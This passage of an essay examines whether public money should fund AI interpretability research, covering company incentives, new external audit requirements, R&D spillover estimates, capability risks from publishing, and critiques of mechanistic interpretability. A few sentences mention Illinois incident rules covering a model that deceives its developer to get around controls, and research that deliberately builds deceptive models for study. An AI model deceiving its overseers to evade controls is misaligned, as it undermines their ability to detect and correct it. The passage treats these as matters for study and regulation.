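### What AI companies gain from interpretability

A year later, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to work out which kinds of safety research companies would neglect. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, they collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen were about interpretability, second only to the 31 on training models with human feedback. About two-thirds of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suspected that this work owed more to the company's history and values than to incentives that all AI companies share.

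They then asked how each type of research would affect a company's reputation, its position with regulators and the usefulness of its products. They expected interpretability research to have little effect on reputation among customers, who rarely notice such work, but to give a company a real advantage in hiring, because skilled engineers do notice. Regulation could be a reason for or against doing the research. A company that understands its models well would find it easier to comply with rules requiring AI decisions to be explainable, but progress in interpretability might also encourage governments to pass such rules sooner. They thought that understanding a model would help engineers improve it, but that the benefits were indirect and hard to forecast.

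Since then, the benefits have become more direct. Google now uses probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, at a tiny fraction of the cost of having another language model read every message. Alibaba's Qwen team used features to stop a model from switching into Chinese. For tools like these, a big developer may well be like the firm that gains $12 million from a $10 million tool, so a public grant to build them would probably change nothing. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire also suggest that expertise in the subject has a market price.

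The overall findings are awkward for anyone who thinks companies neglect interpretability. Delaney and colleagues named three areas that might progress slowly without outside money:

- deliberately building small models that misbehave, in order to study them
- the safety of AI systems that interact with each other
- designing AI systems to be safe from the start

Interpretability wasn't among them, and they saw no reason to expect companies to do much less of it. They warned that funders who ignored companies' existing work might pay to duplicate it.

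However, they counted papers, and a paper is the cheapest part of a working tool to produce. A company that publishes a method but withholds the code, the trained artefacts and the model adds one paper to the count and gives outsiders little they can run. The count also leaves out anything the companies chose not to publish.

*Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of federal support for computing by a committee of the US National Research Council, dealt with the same difficulty. It explains that economists claimed only that firms would do less basic research than is worth doing without public money, not that they would do none. Firms have good reasons to do some, because it helps them follow the scientific frontier, spot promising ideas and work out what their rivals are doing. But the report says one "cannot adequately answer the question 'Will there be enough?'" by pointing out that there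 will be some.

Extending the invented example shows this. The firm that gains $12 million has now built its tool, which works only on its own model. For another $1 million, it could write a manual and adapt the tool to other companies' models. That work would be worth $200,000 to the firm and $5 million to everyone else, so the firm doesn't do it. Even though the firm has an excellent interpretability team and publishes its results, society still lacks a manual and an adapted tool worth five times what they would cost.

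Firms can also do too much research. The National Research Council describes companies that redesign a whole product to take a rival's customers with a slight improvement, crowd into the same promising field, or spend heavily to finish a few months before a competitor. It judged that this behavior probably does not cancel out the general shortage of research, but does make it important where public money goes. Sparse autoencoders may be an example of crowding, since Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Goodfire have all trained them. The three companies worked on different models, however, so it is hard to say how much of the work was duplicated.

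### Auditors as customers

Until recently, few organisations outside the AI companies had a reason to pay for looking inside a model. New auditing commitments could change that. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. The companies will also set up internal controls to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, with minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

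In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring audits of some AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The auditor must have proven competence in the safety of such models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fails to comply with its own safety framework faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

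An auditor can spread the cost of one tool over several clients. In the invented example, an auditor who worked for all five firms and charged each an extra $2.4 million to examine its model's internals would take in $12 million from a tool that cost $10 million. Unlike a developer building for itself, an auditor would also want the tool to work on every client's model. This is a serious objection to the claim that nobody will pay for such tools. But an auditor who had spent $10 million on a tool would have little reason to give it to competing auditors, so it might well be closed.

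Demand also depends on what auditors have to examine. In Illinois, they check whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements for a safety framework, a document describing how the developer manages catastrophic risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes this as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. An auditor can do much of this work by reading documents and interviewing staff. If a company commits in its framework to testing its model's internals, the auditor has a reason to check those tests, but if it commits only to testing the model's behaviour, the auditor may never need an interpretability tool.

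The law also requires developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours, including some in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls. A tool that could recognise deception in a model's activations would help developers notice such incidents, but it would also give them more to report. Delaney and colleagues saw a similar problem with research that deliberately builds deceptive models, because a company that knows about a fault is easier to sue for negligence.

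Delaney and colleagues warned that outside evaluators might be lenient with the companies that hire them, as some financial auditors have been. Morrison Foerster notes that payment in Illinois cannot depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor and may prefer one who doesn't look too closely. The new duties will create customers for audits, but it is too early to tell how many will want to see inside the models.

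### Too little research, or the wrong kind

Total spending on interpretability could be high enough and still leave some kinds of work underfunded. Three likely candidates are maintenance, replication and tools that work across companies' models. The evidence that these are underfunded is mostly about incentives. Delaney and colleagues' categories do not separate new methods from repeats of old experiments, so their count cannot show whether companies neglect replication.

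A company has a strong reason to maintain a tool only while its own staff use it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from some of the long-term research that produced their public releases. They haven't necessarily abandoned the tools, but outsiders now depend on people whose main work is elsewhere. Maintenance also adds little to the hiring advantage that encourages companies to publish tools.

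Companies also have little reason to replicate a rival's finding unless they plan to use the method themselves, because the company that announces it first gets most of the credit. Outsiders have better reasons to check, but they can't repeat an experiment on a model whose parameters are secret. The National Research Council observed that people tend to trust results less when the methods behind them are hidden. The lack of replication is a serious loss for interpretability, because a misleading explanation of a model can look as convincing as a correct one.

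Tools that work across companies resemble technical standards, which the National Research Council treats as a classic case of market failure. Everybody who buys nuts and bolts benefits from standard thread sizes, and the benefit grows as more manufacturers adopt them. But a single manufacturer may gain too little to justify designing a standard and giving it to the whole industry. The council suggested that governments pay for such work directly or support companies in doing it together. Interpretability could benefit from similar standards, such as a common way to request activations from any model, or an agreed test of whether an explanation is accurate. Watney saw the same problem in tests of AI performance, where companies tend to publicise, or invent, tests that make their own models look good.

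The evidence for this argument is mixed. A university group with a federal grant built NNsight, which fits the argument. But Anthropic, a private company, also released circuit-tracing tools that worked on other companies' models, if only because its own models were closed.

Companies may also try too few approaches. Arrow argued that early in research, when nobody knows which approach is best, researchers should try many and drop the weaker ones as results come in. Each decision should draw on everything learned so far, so projects need to share information freely. Nelson made a similar point in 2006, and complained that some holders of patents on scientific findings had used them to shut out competing researchers. The owner of a closed interpretability tool can shut out competitors without a patent. When the few companies with large teams all turn towards work that produces useful results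 within a year or so, slower approaches, including any that would have turned out to be right, lose most of their funding at once.

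## The spillover argument and its limits

Nelson and Arrow explained why research should be worth more to society than to the firm that pays for it, but they did not measure the difference. Economists who have tried to measure it call the yearly gain to the paying firm the private return, and the yearly gain to everyone, including that firm, the social return. As the gap between the two returns widens, firms leave undone more research that would be worthwhile for society.

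### Firms that share technology and firms that share customers

When one firm does research, another may benefit by learning from it or lose customers to the better product that results. A study that only measured how firms fare when others in their industry spend more on research would mix these two effects.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated knowledge spillovers from competition for customers by measuring two kinds of closeness between American companies. Firms are close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and close in the product market if they sell in the same industries. Their 2010 draft gives an example from their data, which ran from 1981 to 2001. IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel had similar patents, but only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola competed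 in chips. Apple could therefore learn from Intel's research without losing customers to Intel.

To calculate closeness in technology, the economists listed the share of each firm's patents that fell into each of several hundred classes. If Tᵢ is the list for firm i and Tⱼ the list for firm j, their closeness is

TECHᵢⱼ = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) / (|Tᵢ| × |Tⱼ|)

The result is 0 if the firms have no class in common and 1 if their shares are identical. A firm with all its patents in chips and a firm with half in chips and half in screens score 0.71. The same formula, applied to shares of sales by industry, measures closeness in the product market. For each firm, the economists then calculated two weighted totals of all other firms' accumulated research spending. The total weighted by patent closeness represents research the firm might learn from, and the total weighted by product-market closeness represents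 research by its competitors.

Research by technological neighbours should raise a firm's patents, productivity and market value, while research by competitors should lower its market value but have little effect on its knowledge. However, a scientific breakthrough could lead neighbouring firms to spend more and do better at the same time, which could be mistaken for firms learning from each other. The economists therefore used changes in federal and state tax credits, which make research cheaper for some firms than others for reasons unrelated to new discoveries.

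They found both effects, and the learning effect was much larger. Their main estimates were a private return of about 21 per cent and a social return of about 55 per cent, which means that another $100 of research produced roughly $21 of extra output a year for the firm that paid and $55 for the economy as a whole. The private figure includes sales taken from competitors, while the social figure leaves them out because the competitors lose what the firm gains.

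The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The 2010 draft put the private return at 20 per cent and the social return at 38 per cent. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, applied the method to more firms and to data up to 2015, and got 14 and 58 per cent. The social return was therefore about two to four times the private one, depending on the version. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) reports little consensus on how large the benefits of research are. Bloom and his co-authors also found lower social returns at small firms, which tend to work in niches where few others can use what they learn.

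### What it would cost to replace free software

Open-source software is a closer comparison for open tools, but it has no sales to add up. In a Harvard Business School working paper, *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou instead estimated the cost of replacing it. *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a blog post about the paper, explains that for each package firms use, the economists counted the lines of code, estimated how many hours a programmer would need to write them from scratch, and multiplied the hours by wages from around the world.

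The software developer Willison (2025) quotes two estimates of what it would cost to rewrite all the widely used packages. Writing each package once would cost $4.15 billion. If every firm had to write its own copy of each package it uses, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, and firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now. The second estimate is about 2,100 times the first because it counts the same work again for each firm.

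The $8.8 trillion doesn't measure welfare, meaning how much better off people are because the software exists. Suppose 1,000 firms use a free package that would cost $100,000 to write, and each gets $20,000 of value from it. Writing it 1,000 times would cost $100 million, but no firm would spend $100,000 to gain $20,000. If the package disappeared and nobody replaced it, the firms would lose $20 million in total. More likely, a software company would write it again and sell it to them for a few hundred dollars each. Society would then lose $100,000 worth of programmers' time, plus the value to any users who couldn't afford the new price.

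When a firm loses a package, its loss is the smaller of the package's value to the firm and the cost of replacing it. The sum of replacement costs is therefore an upper limit on what the firms would lose. It isn't an upper limit for society, because it leaves out the people who buy those firms' products.

Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, calls the paper fundamentally flawed, though helpful in parts. One of his complaints is that the larger figure depends heavily on which programming languages the economists chose to include. He also notes that the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, sponsored the research.

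### Why the estimates don't carry over

There may be no estimate of either kind for interpretability, and neither method would be easy to apply. Bloom and his co-authors needed data on patents, sales and share prices, but interpretability researchers mostly publish their methods instead of patenting them. NDIF and Transluce have no share price, and Google's reflects everything the company does. The method also needs firms that share a technology without sharing customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share both, so it would be hard to separate what they gain by learning from each other from what they lose by competing.

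There is also little reason to think that interpretability research earns the average return. The 55 per cent figure covers research on everything from drugs to telephones. It is also a gross return, so it does not deduct for knowledge going out of date. That omission matters a good deal for a sparse autoencoder that fits one layer of one model.

Safety benefits are largely missing from these figures too. A review of the evidence by Frontier Economics, a consultancy, notes that such studies measure firms' output or productivity and leave out effects on health, wellbeing and the environment. It concludes that they almost certainly understate the social return. This is less certain for interpretability, because measured output leaves out both the accidents that were prevented and the harms that have yet to occur.

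The software method fails in other ways. Counting lines of code would badly undervalue an autoencoder, because its program may be short even though training it can take enormous amounts of computing power. It would also miss the years of research into what the program should do. The method also assumes that each user could build a replacement, but a university couldn't build its own probe for Gemini however much it spent, because the model's internals are secret.

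### Knowledge, safer deployment and science

Without a total, the best alternative is to look at who gains and how. The benefits to people who didn't pay fall into three groups: knowledge that other researchers can use, fewer accidents and crimes when companies deploy AI, and discoveries in other sciences.

Knowledge spillovers are the easiest to observe, because researchers cite each other, and the closest to what Bloom and his co-authors measured. When Anthropic publishes a method and Alibaba uses it to repair a model, Alibaba gains something it didn't pay for. Some of these gains will go to direct competitors, which gives companies a reason to hold back their most useful results.

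Safer deployment could be the largest benefit, but it is the hardest to measure. To value a probe that screens for cyberattacks, someone would have to estimate how many attacks would have succeeded without it. Part of the benefit is also private. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mentions decisions that companies must by law be able to explain. If interpretability made it possible to use AI for these decisions, Anthropic could charge for the service.

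Amodei also expects benefits for science, where models predict patterns in DNA and proteins that people struggle to understand. The best worked example is Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The company Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human DNA and the chemical tags attached to it. Prima Mente used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. The data came from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

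Goodfire's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer to find out what the model was detecting, then calculated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine closely followed the length of the DNA fragments. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to the chemical tags, not fragment length.

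To test the idea without the large model, Goodfire built a simple classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length. On 25 people from a separate group, it scored 0.78, on the scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A classifier based on the chemical tags scored 0.55, and one based on estimates of which cells the DNA came from scored 0.54. Combining all three raised the score to 0.84.

With only 25 people, these differences could easily be luck. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap a great deal, running from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for chemical tags. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. For now, the result is a promising hypothesis that a person would probably not have thought to test first.

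Goodfire's finding is only partly a spillover. Goodfire presents Prima Mente as a customer, so one of the main beneficiaries was able to pay. But Goodfire published the finding, and any laboratory that can measure DNA fragments may now check it. Goodfire also relied on a type of autoencoder that Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda had published in 2024, and it owed them nothing for using it. If a blood test eventually results, patients will benefit from work that began as an attempt to understand language models.

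### When insight speeds up capabilities

According to Goodfire's customer page, the analysis also gave Prima Mente ideas for improving the model's design. That is welcome in a model that analyzes blood samples, but some researchers worry about the same thing happening with the most powerful general-purpose models, because understanding a model could help developers increase its capabilities faster than anyone learns to control it.

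Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, describe three ways this could happen. An attempt to make a model easier to understand might also make it work better. A finding might give somebody else the idea for a better design. Or a tool might let developers see sooner whether a change had worked, and so try more changes. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two examples of the second and none of the first, and thought most advances had come from broad insights and trial and error, with little help from a detailed understanding of models.

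They did not find the lack of harm so far very reassuring, since it might only mean that the tools were still weak. They thought a tool's power to improve models probably grows in step with its usefulness for safety. One contributor to their post, who signed as Lucius, thought that safety would require researchers to understand models well enough to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training a model. Anyone who knew that much could probably build far more capable systems too.

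Not everyone regards faster progress as a harm. *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford, cites improvements that came from studying attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens, as evidence that interpretability is useful. Bloom and his co-authors' method would also count a more capable model as a gain, since it raises productivity. Whether to count it as a loss instead depends on how dangerous one thinks more capable AI would be.

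### Induction heads and H3

Both of Hobbhahn and Chan's examples go back to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022), which described induction heads, parts of a model's attention mechanism that complete repeated sequences. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Olsson and colleagues suggested that these heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Their evidence was strong for small, simple models but only correlational for larger ones.

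Attention takes a lot of computation because it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the work. State-space models avoid this by carrying forward a running summary, but they used to be worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) and designed a state-space layer called H3.

They began by giving tiny models two puzzles. In the one they named after induction heads, a model sees a string of symbols with a special marker somewhere in it. The marker appears again at the end, and the model has to recall which symbol followed it the first time. The other puzzle, associative recall, requires a model to remember several pairs and supply the missing half of one. The percentages of correct answers were:

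| Puzzle | S4D (older state-space design) | Gated State Spaces (older state-space design) | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 35.6 | 6.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Associative recall | 86.0 | 78.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The older designs were poor at recalling what came after a particular event and at comparing tokens far apart. Fu and colleagues gave H3 one component that keeps recent tokens in a short, shifting memory, another that can store a token for the rest of the text, and multiplication steps that check whether two tokens match.

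Interpretability research contributed to H3. Fu and colleagues write that the work on induction heads inspired their puzzles, and according to Hobbhahn and Chan, the researchers who wrote both capability papers confirmed that it was a core motivation. But it contributed more to the puzzles than to the design of the layer, which the H3 paper describes as "loosely inspired by linear attention", an earlier way to reduce the computation that attention requires. Associative recall also long predates induction heads. *Zoology* (2023) traces research on it back to the 1960s.

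The effect on performance was also smaller than it appears from the headline result. Fu and colleagues compared the perplexity of models with about 125 million parameters on web pages. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. An ordinary model with attention throughout scored 20.6. H3 scored 21.0, much better than Gated State Spaces at 24.0. The headline result was that a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the ordinary model, scoring 19.6. But a hybrid of Gated State Spaces with two attention layers scored 19.8, although Gated State Spaces had failed the induction puzzle almost completely. Using H3, which drew partly on interpretability, instead of Gated State Spaces in the hybrid therefore improved perplexity by only 0.2 points.

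*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), the other paper that Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind, built on H3 and reported that small models' scores on associative recall tracked how well larger models predicted real text. If that holds generally, developers could test designs cheaply on such puzzles before paying for a full training run, which would be an example of interpretability speeding up their work. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, places H3 in a line of state-space designs that leads to the better-known Mamba. It also calls FlashConv, the fast software released with H3, a direct ancestor of later programs for running such models. But FlashConv came from work on using graphics processors efficiently and did not depend on induction heads.

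In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online discussion of H3, one participant said they knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had lasted as models grew. Another replied that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in safety. H3 shows that harmful spillovers are possible, but one modest improvement can't show how common or large they are.

### How harm changes the case for a subsidy

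Even a small chance of a large harm can reverse the economic argument for a subsidy. Suppose a research project costs $5 million and would bring $3 million to the firm that did it and $6 million to everyone else. The firm would turn it down, society would lose $4 million of net benefit, and a subsidy would make sense. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the published results lead to an advance in capabilities that does $500 million of damage. The expected harm is $5 million, so the project now has an expected net loss of $1 million.

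All amounts below are in millions of dollars. The last row describes a different project, which is more profitable for the firm.

| Project | Gain to firm | Gain to others | Expected harm | Cost | Net value to society | Would the firm do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of harm | 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 | +4 | No |
| 0.5% chance of harm | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 5 | +1.5 | No |
| 1% chance of harm | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | −1 | No |
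| Profitable but harmful | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −1 | Yes |

The net benefit changes sign at a probability of 0.8 per cent, and nobody can estimate such a probability accurately enough to know whether a project is above or below that threshold. The same problem applies to the $10 million tool discussed earlier, whose $13 million net benefit would become a net loss if the expected harm exceeded that amount.

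Let v be the gain to the firm, w the gain to others, h the expected harm and c the cost. A subsidy changes the firm's decision only if v is less than c, and is worth paying only if v + w − h is greater than c. If h is greater than w, the two conditions cannot both hold, so no project that a firm has turned down would be worth subsidising. In the last row of the table, the private return is higher than the social return, the reverse of what Bloom and his co-authors found for research in general. The firm does too much of this work even without a subsidy, and a government would have reason to restrain it.

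If Hobbhahn and Chan are right that benefits and harms grow together, building better tools won't solve the problem. If the harms are larger than the benefits, doubling both leaves the harms larger and doubles the gap.

The harm also counts only if it wouldn't have happened without the grant. If a grant brings an advance forward by six months, the harm is six months of earlier exposure to the danger. A commenter on *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* quoted an argument that this could be worthwhile, because although capabilities might arrive six months sooner, everyone would have tools for looking inside their models and would use them. People who think those six months are crucial for preparing would reach the opposite conclusion.

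### Publishing less, or publishing selectively

Secrecy would reduce both the harm and the benefit. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest a compromise in which researchers first show risky findings to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely. In the example with a 1 per cent chance of harm, suppose that limited circulation cut the gain to others from $6 million to $4 million and the expected harm from $5 million to $1 million. The project would go from a net loss of $1 million to a net benefit of $1 million. But its results would be a club good, so the example would support funding interpretability, not open tools.

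In his contribution to the post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said he would go further if he could coordinate everyone. He imagined a large community that shared its findings internally, kept them from the rest of the world and promised not to use them to improve capabilities. Neel Nanda preferred to publish. He thought the field was still bad at interpretability and needed many more people, including academics who are enthusiastic about capabilities. He also thought worrying about every indirect effect would paralyse the field, and he cared more about which research people chose to do in the first place.

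Secrecy probably harms tools more than ideas. The argument about the six months also included a comparison between interpretability software and the early motor car, which improved through thousands of small changes made by its users. A library that only a dozen trusted researchers can download will have fewer users to find its bugs than an open one.

The risk also varies with the type of work. Hobbhahn and Chan consider fundamental insights into how models work the most dangerous to publish, because they can lead to new designs. They think probes and other detection methods carry less risk, and that further evidence for an existing finding carries very little. Replication, which companies have little reason to pay for, is therefore among the safest things a government could fund. The risk of well-maintained tools that work on every company's models is harder to judge, because they would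 both help developers test changes to their models and help outsiders check them.

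## Whether public money would buy useful research

A shortage of open tools justifies public funding only if the money produces useful research that would not otherwise happen. Officials find it hard to avoid paying for work that firms would have done anyway. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, suggested rewarding programme managers who choose projects that benefit society, but withholding the reward when a firm would have gone ahead without a subsidy. He thought such a system would be difficult to run. A manager who wants a record of successes will favour safe projects, which firms would often have paid for themselves.

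### Public money and researchers' pay

Most research money goes on salaries. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used data from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households, to study how pay changed when federal research spending rose. Scientists' pay rose significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely related to defence. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers saw no such increase, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article that discusses the study. A general economic boom would probably have raised their pay too, so it is unlikely to explain the increase.

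Goolsbee's explanation was that the supply of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so extra money partly buys higher salaries for the people already there. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. On that basis, a programme credited with 150 years of researchers' work produced between 100 and 115. The higher salaries also crowd out private research, because employers without federal money have to match them. A computer manufacturer with no grant, for example, must pay its electrical engineers more to keep them, and can then afford less research of its own.

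Goolsbee inferred the loss of private research from pay, but Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, measured private research spending directly and found that public money increased it. They compared private research spending with earlier government funding, using data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on firms in France. Governments may favour industries that are already about to expand, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so they used predicted changes in defence research, which depend more on military needs than on an industry's prospects. A 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research.

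Private spending could rise just because firms paid the same people more. Moretti and the same co-authors checked for this in a 2019 draft, which had a slightly lower estimate of 4.3 per cent. They examined wages and employment, and concluded that firms had employed more researchers.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because pay and the amount of research can rise together unless the supply of researchers is completely fixed. Goolsbee's correction also leaves at least two-thirds of the estimated effect. Other evidence favours Moretti and his co-authors, though not decisively. ITIF, a think tank that argues for public research funding, reported in 2020 that most studies find 10 to 30 cents of extra private research for each dollar governments spend on university or government laboratories. The economists David and Hall found more than 50 papers on how public and private research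 interact, but still described the subject as one of the "darkest patches of terrain" in the study of technology.

### A field of perhaps 150 people

The defence result is hard to apply to interpretability because it predicts the increase in private spending as a percentage of what companies already spend. Suppose governments spent $10 million a year on interpretability and companies spent $200 million. If public funding rose by 10 per cent, or $1 million, the formula would predict an extra $10 million to $12 million of company research in response, which is implausible.

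Goolsbee's mechanism fits better, because the field is tiny. In 2025, the start-up Goodfire guessed in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, most of them at a few companies and academic laboratories. Goodfire wants more investment in the field, and the number has probably grown since, but experienced people are still scarce.

Suppose 150 researchers each cost $400,000 a year, which their employers pay from fixed budgets totalling $60 million. A government adds $12 million, expecting to hire 30 more people. If nobody new enters the field, pay rises to $480,000. The grants then employ 25 people, all hired away from other employers, and the field does no more research than before. If better pay attracts some newcomers, pay might rise only to $450,000, and the field would grow by 10 people.

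Big AI companies don't really have fixed budgets for interpretability work. They can usually outbid a university for someone they want to keep, because a salary is small compared with what they spend on processors. New grants would most likely draw staff from other universities and nonprofits, which make many of the open tools. A careless grant programme could hire the maintainer of one open library to start another.

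Moving a researcher can still be worthwhile. If she leaves a company's internal project to work on an open tool, the total amount of research stays the same, but more of it is the kind that markets underfund. However, the move sacrifices whatever she would have discovered with access to the company's own models.

The supply of researchers can also grow beyond the current head count, because people from other parts of machine learning can switch fields. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote its circuit-tracing library, so newcomers with good supervision can evidently produce useful tools. Grants that train such people should cause less crowding out than grants that compete for established researchers.

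### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do a growing share of research, including research on other AI systems. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote descriptions of what individual neurons in a language model do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent chose the neurons for some of the safety experiments. People used to do this kind of work by reading many examples.

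Cheaper labour weakens the crowding-out objection. If agents cut the labour cost of a project with $700,000 in salaries and $300,000 in computing by 80 per cent, the total falls to $440,000, and $10 million pays for 22 such projects instead of 10. Computing rises from 30 per cent of the cost to 68 per cent, or more if running the agents counts as computing. Interpretability accounts for a small part of the world's demand for processors, so grants for computing time are unlikely to raise the price much, whereas grants to hire from a pool of 150 specialists could easily raise salaries.

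AI agents make research labor cheaper, but an agent working for a university can't trace a calculation through a closed model any better than a professor can. A grant won't change that if the developer refuses access. Public money for salaries therefore does less good than it used to, compared with money for computing power or an agreement that opens up a model.

Automation also changes which tools need a subsidy. In the earlier example, writing the manual and adapting the tool cost $1 million, and the results were worth $200,000 to the firm and $5 million to everyone else. If agents could do this work for $100,000, the firm would do it without a grant. At $300,000, the firm would still refuse, but a grant would produce the same benefit for less than a third of the original cost. Maintenance and documentation are routine enough that agents may reduce the shortage of both without public help.

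Checking is harder to automate, because agents can produce plausible explanations of a model faster than people can tell which ones are true. Tigges and colleagues tested their agents' descriptions partly by whether the descriptions could predict when a neuron would fire. A bad test would let thousands of wrong descriptions through, so good tests become more valuable as descriptions become easier to produce.

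### The case against mechanistic interpretability

More research helps only if it produces useful results. In the AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recommend putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to explain a model through its neurons and the circuits they form. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking individual molecules.

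They also doubt that a useful explanation could be short enough for anyone to understand. The parameters of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph at a time. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a much smaller model would probably have worked just as well. A short explanation must therefore leave out exceptions, and the danger from an AI system often lies in unusual cases.

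This is a good argument against hoping to explain a whole model, but a weaker one against explaining a particular behaviour. The Dallas graph explained one answer, and the Qwen team needed only one feature to stop a model from slipping into Chinese. But the objection is still as strong for an auditor who wants to show that a model will never deceive its users, because the auditor has to rule out the exceptions too.

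Hendrycks and Hiscott put more weight on the field's record. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers gave some of the model's layers random values, so they could hardly have shown what the model had learned. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded to something else. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the team slightly changed the question format. Sparse autoencoders later performed worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

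Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent". That is too harsh now that Google runs probes in Gemini. But those probes are closer to the alternative the two recommend, representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns across many neurons without explaining each neuron's part. Hendrycks has worked on representation engineering himself, so he is not neutral. A library such as NNsight, which reads and changes activations, is useful for both approaches. A government that agreed with Hendrycks and Hiscott could therefore still fund open tools, though it would probably not pay for a large collection of autoencoders.

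Sharkey and colleagues, many of whom work on mechanistic interpretability, raise several of the same doubts in their review. They think the field has a long way to go. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers have only a weak theory of what a network's basic units are. They also need better ways to check whether an explanation is right. Probes reveal correlations, which may have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer. For instance, a probe might detect from a model's activations that a question is in formal English, even if the model ignores this when answering. The review treats these as problems to solve, and a funder has to judge whether money would solve them.

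### A reply from inside the field

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) accept in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that much of the research has had little practical effect, but they blame the way researchers judge each other's work. Reviewers may recommend a paper because its method is new, even if nobody has shown that the method is useful, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable.

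Their remedy is to ask what people do differently because of a finding. They call work actionable if it leads someone to make a decision outside interpretability that they would not have made otherwise. They then assess how precisely the work specifies that action and how well the evidence shows that it helps. A remark that a result "could inform safety research" scores poorly on both counts. In one of their better examples, robotics researchers estimated which training demonstrations were making a robot worse, removed them, and got state-of-the-art results with 33 per cent of the original data. In another, researchers extracted new chess concepts from a model and taught them to human players.

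Orgad and colleagues admit that such successes are a small part of the literature. They also cite the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting or further training often changed a model's behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods did. They argue that nobody can fully establish a model's aims without looking inside it, which explains why success would be valuable but doesn't show that it is likely.

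A grant could require researchers to compare their tool with simply prompting the model, and to test it on a large model doing a realistic task. But many public agencies choose projects by asking other academics to review them. If Orgad and colleagues are right about what those academics reward, an ordinary grant competition would fund more of the same kind of research.

### The neuron findings of late 2026

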